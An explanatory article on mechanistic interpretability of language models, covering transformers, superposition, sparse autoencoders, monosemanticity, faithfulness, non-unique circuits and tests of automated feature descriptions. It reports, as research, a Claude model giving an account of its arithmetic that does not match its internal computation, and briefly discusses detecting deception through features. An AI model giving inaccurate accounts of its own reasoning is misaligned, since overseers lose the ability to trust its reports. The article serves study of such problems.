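# Interpretable Patterns Inside Large Language Models: What Counts as One and How to Judge Claims of Progress

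## What researchers look at inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the procedure that trains such a model, but not the rules the trained model follows, which are encoded in billions of numerical weights that nobody can simply read. So researchers look for patterns in the model's internal numbers that a person can understand, and describe what each one represents or does. For example, they might say that one pattern responds to places in Texas and another makes the model more likely to name a capital city.

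*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread one concept over many units. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected an older kind of language network by hand found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2020, researchers studying image models in a programme called "Circuits" proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Much of the present work on language models grew out of that programme.

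Every description in this field is about some particular number or set of numbers, and it matters a lot which ones.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Anthropic does not publish Claude's dimensions, so the sizes below come from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

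The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a list of 4,096 numbers. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running list that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Any number or list of numbers that the model computes along the way is called an activation.

The stream then passes through 32 layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, is the only part that moves information from one token to another. The model computes a list called a query for the token "is", and a list called a key for "is" and each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The model mixes information from the tokens in proportion to these weights and adds the result to the stream at "is". This is how information computed at "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence.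 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measured how far this influence reaches in Llama and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

The second part is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It turns the 4,096 numbers into 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and turns the result back into 4,096 numbers, which it adds to the stream. Each of the 14,336 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron also has a fixed list of output weights. The model multiplies that list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream, so a neuron has an input side (what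 makes it active) and an output side (what it changes).

The bookkeeping for a layer is just addition:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After 32 layers, the stream at "is" equals the original list from the table plus 64 additions. The model turns this final list into one score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Dallas" and "Texas", with scores of 5, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

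### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

Neurons, the numbers inside the MLP, are a more obvious thing to interpret than the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason. One could replace every number in the stream with a mixture of the others, undo the mixing in the weights that read from the stream, and end up with an identical model, so no single number in the stream has special standing. This doesn't work inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. That makes the network's patterns somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

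A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation in a list. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results measures how strongly the direction is present. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions became well known through word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list near the one for "queen".

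A feature is a pattern of activation, usually a direction, that someone proposes as a unit of what the model represents. The term has no settled definition, and Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input, which would include "cat plus car". The second counts only concepts that humans understand, which excludes anything a model has learned that humans have not. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, so that calling a pattern a feature requires evidence that it both predicts the presence of a concept and affects what the model does with that concept.

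A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues reported that features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to push the output towards "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding such a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

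Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in the plain neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons that mattered for the answer. They chose 23 of these by hand because the descriptions looked especially meaningful, and the 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". This is good evidence that those neurons matter, but the explanation leaves out the other 234, and the selection favoured neurons that were easy to describe.

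### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Many neurons are hard to describe briefly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron with one meaning is monosemantic, although people disagree about what counts as one meaning.

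Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. It is harder to explain why the model still works despite the overlap.

Elhage and colleagues studied this with tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

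The pentagon shows when superposition works and when it fails. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1. Measuring along its own direction gives 1, along its two neighbours' directions 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a threshold can remove the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are present, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, which is a serious error. Superposition is therefore most useful when features are sparse, because such combinations are then rare. It is also much easier in larger spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

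This explains how superposition could work, but it does not establish that superposition explains the neurons in large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and other researchers have argued that it was a misdiagnosis.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.69. Training would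 therefore favour the neuron with two meanings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, reading neurons one at a time is the wrong approach, and researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

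1. The encoder takes an activation x and computes how active each feature is: f = ReLU(W_e x + b). Each row of the matrix W_e tests for one feature, and b sets the thresholds.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from those features: x' = W_d f + c. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant.
3. The loss adds the squared difference between x and x' to a penalty on the total feature activation: loss = ‖x − x'‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The number λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

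As an example with invented numbers, let x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), and let the dictionary hold four features, one more than the three numbers in x. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature, every entry of b is −0.05, and c is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Match with x | Activation after b and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
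| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
| D | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.16 | 0 |

Only A and B are active. The decoder computes 1.95 × A + 0.95 × B = (1.17, 1.56, 0.95), which is close to x. The squared error is 0.005, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2.90 = 0.290, so the loss is 0.295.

The copy is slightly too small. With b at zero, the activations would be exactly 2 and 1 and the copy would be perfect, but the penalty would rise to 0.300, so the total loss would be higher. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect, and it is one reason researchers developed other sparsity rules. A top-k SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Designers also usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

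Training repeats this calculation over many activations and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not measure meaning, so the directions it finds have no names. A person or another language model has to name them afterwards by looking at texts that activate each one. Good reconstruction also does not show that these directions are the ones the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats recovering the underlying structure as a separate question from scoring well on the loss.

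Researchers often use two related tools, transcoders and probes. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a wide layer of sparse features, so that the features stand in for the MLP's computation. Dunefsky (2024) applied transcoders to language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. High accuracy indicates that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

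### Plausible and faithful explanations

All of these tools produce explanations for people to read, and an explanation can be good in two different ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example of the first without the second. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, its explanation described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Most people would accept this explanation because it is the method they learned at school and it gives the right answer.

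The features that the researchers traced looked different from the model's account of carrying. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel path handled the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave that account. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

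The two-path explanation also needs to be faithful to the original model. It comes from a substitute model, built from transcoder features, that only partly reproduces the original. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence against the schoolbook account is fairly strong, but the substitute could have missed other paths.

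Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. A convincing but false explanation may even be worse than none, for example when a judge sees one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

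Jacovi and Goldberg call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn". Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so they want researchers to measure how faithful it is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This has proved difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

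## Theory: what it can mean to call a pattern interpretable

Researchers usually call a neuron or feature interpretable when it seems to have one meaning that a person can put into words. There are several ways to check for this, and they can give conflicting results. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a neuron or feature is monosemantic (has only one meaning).

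### Five criteria and one invented unit

A hypothetical unit has an activation of 3 whenever a model reads the word "Java" and 0 on every other word. The text is about the programming language in 80% of these cases and about the Indonesian island in the other 20%. When active, the unit raises the scores of both "code" and "Indonesia", and other parts of the model lower the score of whichever word does not fit.

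| Criterion | Verdict on the "Java" unit |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Passes if sharing a word is enough, fails if the texts must share a subject |
| It reliably detects one concept | Perfect for "the word Java", but wrong 20% of the time for "the programming language" |
| It has a short description | Passes, with "the word Java" |
| It plays one causal role | Unclear. It always adds the same list to the residual stream, but switching it off makes "code" less likely in some texts and "Indonesia" less likely in others |
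| It cannot be split further | Fails if two units, one for each meaning, would explain the model's next words better |

Having a short description is the easiest criterion to meet. The description "the word Java" correctly predicts every activation of the unit, but someone who knew only this description would not guess that the unit makes "Indonesia" more likely.

Real neurons may work in a similar way. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active for both a lender and a riverside may simply be responding to the word "bank". In that case the neuron has one meaning, though probably not the kind that people were looking for. Standard measures would attribute its activity to superposition, as if it had compressed two unrelated concepts. By contrast, Gouki, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation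 of Polysemous Words*, expect features to distinguish the meanings of one word. The usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity do not assess this ability, so they test for it directly, and the "Java" unit would fail their test.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of this disagreement disappears once we recognize that the criteria serve different purposes. Some only provide evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand, which is a different property. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

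The "Java" unit does fairly well on the first condition. Its activation is 3 in both kinds of text, so later layers cannot get the intended meaning from it, and the only variable it can carry is "this word is Java". Whether it meets the second condition depends on what one wants to explain. Treating the two kinds of text separately helps explain why the model predicted "Indonesia", but adds nothing to an explanation of how it copies the word correctly. These two conditions seem better than the longer list because they concern what the model computes, but the researcher still has to choose the level of detail.

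### Who decides what counts as one concept

A formula from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) shows how much this choice can matter. The method presents each concept on a list to the network by itself, at strength 1, and records the neuron's activation. The score is:

r = largest activation / sum of all positive activations

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron is never active. A neuron that is active for only one concept has an r of 1. The paper counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999, and called this threshold arbitrary.

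If the list contains "the word Java", the invented unit scores 3/3 = 1. If the list has separate entries for the language and the island, it scores 3/6 = 0.5. With two more entries, for Java coffee and the Java Sea, it scores 3/12 = 0.25, although nothing about the unit has changed. This is less of a problem in a toy network, where the researchers choose the features themselves, than in a language model, where somebody has to write the list.

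Newer scores often have the same problem. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), two existing scores need concept labels from outside the model. A third avoids labels by checking whether a separate encoder gives similar representations to the images that activate a unit, so the encoder's categories replace the human ones. The paper proposes a score that needs neither labels nor a separate encoder. This removes one source of arbitrariness, but anyone who wants to know what a unit means still has to describe it themselves.

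Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat the problem as matching the concepts people want to explain with the units they use to explain them. Ideally, each concept has one unit and each unit has one concept. If a dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts, it must either leave some concepts out or put several into one feature. If it has more, some features will be unused or will duplicate others. This assumes that each layer has a right number of concepts, but nobody can observe that number in a language model.

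Concepts also differ in kind. Zhang and Wang give the example of the word "Socrates" in "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal". A model might respond to the word itself, the fact that it is a name, its place as the subject of a premise, or its role in the logical argument. These concepts can't be ordered by level of detail, because none is a finer or coarser version of another.

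Zhang and Wang say that the evidence for monosemanticity in language models depends on four choices: how finely to divide the concepts, which texts to test on, what writes the description, and what judges it. The choice of texts alone can change the result. For example, "the programming language Java" would describe the invented unit perfectly if the test texts were all posts from a programming forum.

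Researchers also disagree about whether a concept has to be a human one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require that a domain expert could recognise a concept in a text, whether it is as broad as "sports" or as narrow as "ranked-choice ballot counting". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, which need not have a natural human description. A feature that nobody can describe therefore doesn't represent a concept under the first definition, but under the second it may represent one that people have no word for.

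### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions, but rejects what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks represent everything as directions, each direction has a simple meaning of its own, and a long enough list of directions would therefore describe the whole model. The difference between the two claims matters for safety because some researchers have suggested listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous.

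One of Smith's objections is that the world may not come divided into simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "greyhound" is a separate concept from "dog" or a version of it. A bigger dictionary does not settle this. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for "red circle", one for "blue square" and so on. These would hide the simple way the model combines colours and shapes. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example.

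Another objection is that some of a model's variables may have no clear meaning in terms of the text. A program that repeats a step ten times might use a counter. People can understand the counter if they understand the loop, but looking at the inputs that make it high or low would not help much. The meaning of a feature could also vary with its use. In small language models, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. Their meanings seemed narrower when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly.

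Perhaps the most serious objection, which Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on something without explicitly representing it anywhere. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The choice results from the whole search, and there may be no activation that represents the reason for it. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but presumably no part of a bacterium represents this goal. If a language model pursued a goal this way, a complete list of its features might not include that goal.

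The best argument for features does not depend on the strong hypothesis. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which people cannot read directly either. To reverse-engineer such a program, someone has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables, because the instructions make little sense otherwise. Features are supposed to be the network's variables. In this picture, a loop counter is a valid feature, and researchers would learn what it means by looking at how the network uses it.

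There is some evidence that learned features are better units than neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues compared the activations that different concepts produce, and found that SAE features separated the concepts better than the original model's neurons did and allowed more precise control. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) examined a property it calls stability, which concerns how well one can distinguish a unit from others. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, more stable units tended to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). That correlation would be surprising if the units were arbitrary, but many stable units could still match no human category.

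None of this requires every part of a model to consist of features, so the case for features and Smith's argument are mostly compatible. They differ in practice when someone wants to show that a model lacks something. Finding a feature that is active when a model deceives people could be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. It is much less reassuring to search a million features and find no sign of deception, because the model might represent deception some other way or not represent it explicitly.

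### Predicting, changing and using a property

Suppose someone finds a feature that is active on positive film reviews. They might claim that it predicts positive sentiment, that they can use it to make the model's output more positive, or that the model itself uses it to classify sentiment. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that these claims need different evidence and that one can be true without the others.

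To show that the feature predicts sentiment, researchers need to test it on new reviews, including difficult ones such as "not a great film", in case the feature only responds to the word "great". They should also compare it with a probe trained on the original activations with the same labels. If the probe does just as well, the feature may still be useful for exploring the model, but it adds little as a predictor. Even perfect prediction would not show that the model uses the feature. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which probes detected properties that came from the word embeddings but that the model did not use afterwards.

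To test their control over sentiment, researchers can increase the feature's activation and see whether the output becomes more positive. They should compare the result with simpler ways of steering the model and check whether the change damages its other abilities. But successful steering does not show that they have found the model's own direction for sentiment. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different steering directions produce indistinguishable behaviour. In experiments on several models, changes at right angles to the original steering directions worked almost as well. The paper also shows that extra assumptions, such as sparsity or consistency across layers, can make the direction unique.

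The claim that the model itself uses the feature is the hardest to support. Researchers need to intervene on the feature and also show that the effect travels by the route that the model normally takes. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with an example that has only three activations:

- On input A, the activations are (2, 0, 1). On input B, they are (0, 0, 0).
- The model's output is the second activation plus the third, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B.
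- The first activation differs between the inputs, but the model ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. The third is the one that makes the difference.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the information. They copy the part of A's activations that lies along this direction, which is also (1, 1, 0), into the run on B. The output for B changes from 0 to 1, as the researcher predicted, but the explanation is wrong. The patch took a difference from the first activation, which the model ignores, and put some of it into the second, which the model was not using. It left the third at 0. Copying the activations one at a time would reveal the mistake, because only the third would change the output.

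Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a feature that the model uses. If a model has two routes to an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for the capital of Texas, switching off a feature in one route may not change the output.

### Agreement and validity

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness does not include a way to measure it. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs give a more formal definition for attributions. An attribution explains an output by giving each word or concept a number for how much it contributed. For a chosen set of interventions and tolerance ξ, an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions.

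1. **Agreement.** The numbers predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. The difference between the observed change and the predicted change must be no larger than ξ.
2. **Validity.** The interventions put the model in situations that its training prepared it for.

For example, suppose a model gives "Jakarta" a score of 5, and an attribution assigns 2 of those points to the concept "Indonesia". Removing the concept should then lower the score to 3. If the score falls to 3.3 instead, the prediction is off by 0.3, so the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5 but fails with a tolerance of 0.1. An attribution can also predict the effects of one set of interventions accurately but not those of another, so calling it faithful means little without specifying the interventions and the allowed error.

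The validity condition exists because an unusual input can change the output just by being unusual. If a researcher replaces a word with something the model never saw in training, the result may be poor evidence of whether the word mattered. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, on texts with some words masked, so an input with a masked word is familiar to the model. When researchers change internal concepts, the definition requires the new values to stay within the range that researchers have observed.

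Steerling-8B also has a layer of concepts just before its output. The score of each possible next word is the sum of the concepts' contributions, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. Removing a concept from this sum changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, so the attribution meets the agreement condition with ξ = 0. This is an advantage over estimating the contributions afterwards, but it holds because of how the company built the final step. The attribution does not explain how the earlier layers determine which concepts are present, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

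They criticize methods that try to explain an ordinary model after training, because nothing in the training makes either condition true. The criticism is fair as a point about guarantees, and it suits a company that builds interpretability into its models, but it does not show that every such explanation is wrong. Researchers can still measure agreement on an ordinary model. Validity is harder to establish because standard training rarely covers the states produced by switching off a neuron or adding a large steering vector.

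An attribution can also be accurate even if the concept's label is incorrect. Madsen and colleagues imagine a concept labeled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. The attribution might predict perfectly what happens when someone removes the concept, even though the label omits gender. They call the accuracy of the attribution causal faithfulness and the accuracy of the label semantic faithfulness. Semantic faithfulness also requires that the named concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction and that the remainder be reported.

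### When several explanations fit

More than one explanation may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data would, in principle, determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the explanations mechanistic interpretability gives of small networks are not identifiable in this sense.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four neurons:

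- n₁ = ReLU(A + B)
- n₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- n₃ = ReLU(A − B)
- n₄ = ReLU(B − A)

The network adds half of (n₁ − 2n₂) to half of (n₃ + n₄), and answers 1 if the total is above 0.25.

| A, B | n₁ − 2n₂ | n₃ + n₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher switches off n₃ and n₄, the totals become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and every answer is still correct. The remaining circuit seems to compute "at least one input is 1, but not both". If they switch off n₁ and n₂ instead, the totals and answers are the same, but the circuit now seems to compute "A without B, or B without A". The two circuits share no neurons and use different intermediate steps, but each reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. We can see from the formulas that the network uses both, but a researcher who stopped after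 finding one perfect circuit would not know this.

Méloux and colleagues tested two interpretation strategies on networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. The first strategy finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then works out what the circuit computes. In a network trained on XOR, they found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 combinations. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interventions to test which parts of the network match its steps. This method, called causal abstraction, has its own limits. It gave 159 perfect mappings.

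These networks are tiny, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a larger model would leave room for fewer explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old and fairly small language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale searched for circuits using 15,840 combinations of settings, all based on published methods, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. When Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about where and how the model does the task, 73% of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

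Some of those differences concerned only the circuit's size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the methods find something beyond chance, but the answer depends a lot on the settings. The study covers only one model and one task.

Networks can also differ internally in ways that can't be seen from their behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small networks that had learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. The researchers looked in each network for the smallest group of units that carried the answer, testing candidates by copying in their activations from a run on another sequence. The smallest group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

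Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. It might be enough that the explanation helps people predict what the model will do or change the model.

This works when the competing explanations agree on what we want to know. Both explanations of the made-up XOR network predict its answer for every input. But if n₁ and n₂ stop working, the explanation "at least one, but not both" suggests that the network will fail, when in fact its answers won't change. The same problem could affect a safety measure that blocks one circuit for a dangerous behaviour while another circuit can still produce it.

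In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that researchers have no precise definition of a valid interpretation, and study how to tell whether two models share an interpretation. This could help researchers decide when a finding about one model should apply to another, though two models might share more than one interpretation.

The pragmatic reply is least convincing when people need to agree on the explanation. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale points out that a circuit helps with this only if a second analyst would submit something compatible. Mahale proposes that at least 80% of reasonable analyses should produce the same statement, even at the most lenient level. For GPT-2 small, 41% of the analyses produced the most common statement.

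## Tests of written descriptions of features

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, so a language model usually writes the short descriptions of what they respond to, such as "plural nouns". Researchers use these descriptions as the features' names when they draw circuits, choose features for steering or search a model for something dangerous. A wrong description can lead to wrong conclusions, so researchers need a way to test the descriptions.

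### How a feature gets its description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline with three steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show another language model 40 short excerpts on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
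3. Give the description to a scorer, also a language model, and test how well it can predict the feature's activity on other excerpts.

For one feature, the excerpts included "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

The choice of excerpts in the second step matters a lot. Researchers have often used only those with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives concise descriptions that fit the strongest activations but miss many weaker ones. Suppose a feature is strongly active on armies retreating and weakly active on many other phrases about going back. Someone who saw only the top excerpts might call it "military retreats", and wouldn't notice the mistake if the test also used only top excerpts. Sampling from the whole range of activations gave better average scores,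 although some descriptions became too broad to be useful.

### Human ratings and simulation

People did much of the early scoring. Bricken and colleagues had a human rater score features against a rubric that covered whether the description made sense across diverse texts and whether it fit the feature's effect on the rest of the model. Paulo and colleagues used a simpler scale to check their automatic scores. Raters gave a description 1 if it was unrelated to an excerpt and 4 if it described the active tokens. Each description's score was its average over at least five excerpts.

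Ratings like these are too slow for millions of features. Raters may also favour plausible descriptions over accurate ones, because someone who has just read "directional movement" can find it in many sentences.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the scoring. They gave GPT-4 a description of a neuron and asked it to simulate the neuron, which means predicting its activation on every token of a text. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

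r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Suppose the true activations on "They will return home soon" are 0, 0, 4, 1 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0. The averages are 1 and 2, the top of the fraction is 16, and the bottom is √(12 × 24), or about 17, so the score is 0.94. The score is high even though the simulator's predictions are too high on three of the five words, because correlation only measures whether the two lists rise and fall together.

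Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features by simulation, token by token, with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $18,700, compared with less than $700 for each of the two main tests they proposed instead.

To save money, researchers usually test descriptions on a mix of the excerpts with the strongest activations and some random ones. A scorer can then do fairly well by telling the two kinds of excerpt apart, even if it can't tell which tokens matter. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured this effect on 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data. Predicting an excerpt's true average activation for all of its tokens gave a mean score of 0.288, even though this ignores differences between tokens within an excerpt. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't have those averages, so this doesn't show that it was exploiting the shortcut, but a score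 in this range is poor evidence that a description picks out the right tokens.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the description and an excerpt and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each excerpt, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens match the description.

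SAEBench, a common set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), its score is the share of correct answers. If most of the excerpts are inactive, a scorer can get a high share by always answering no. Balanced accuracy, which Chen uses, avoids this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active excerpts judged active + share of inactive excerpts judged inactive)

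A scorer that always answers no gets 0.5.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "return" only in articles about tennis, and its description is "the word 'return'". The description would do well on fuzzing, because the scorer would recognise the correct marks. On detection, the scorer would wrongly say that the feature is active in an article about tax returns.

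Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and matched the human ratings about as well, and they have become standard for sparse autoencoders.

A good fuzzing score may have little to do with the description. Chen examined 1,001 past test results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long and nearly always had their strongest activation on the ninth token, so the marks usually included that token in active excerpts and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark got a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language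 models that read it.

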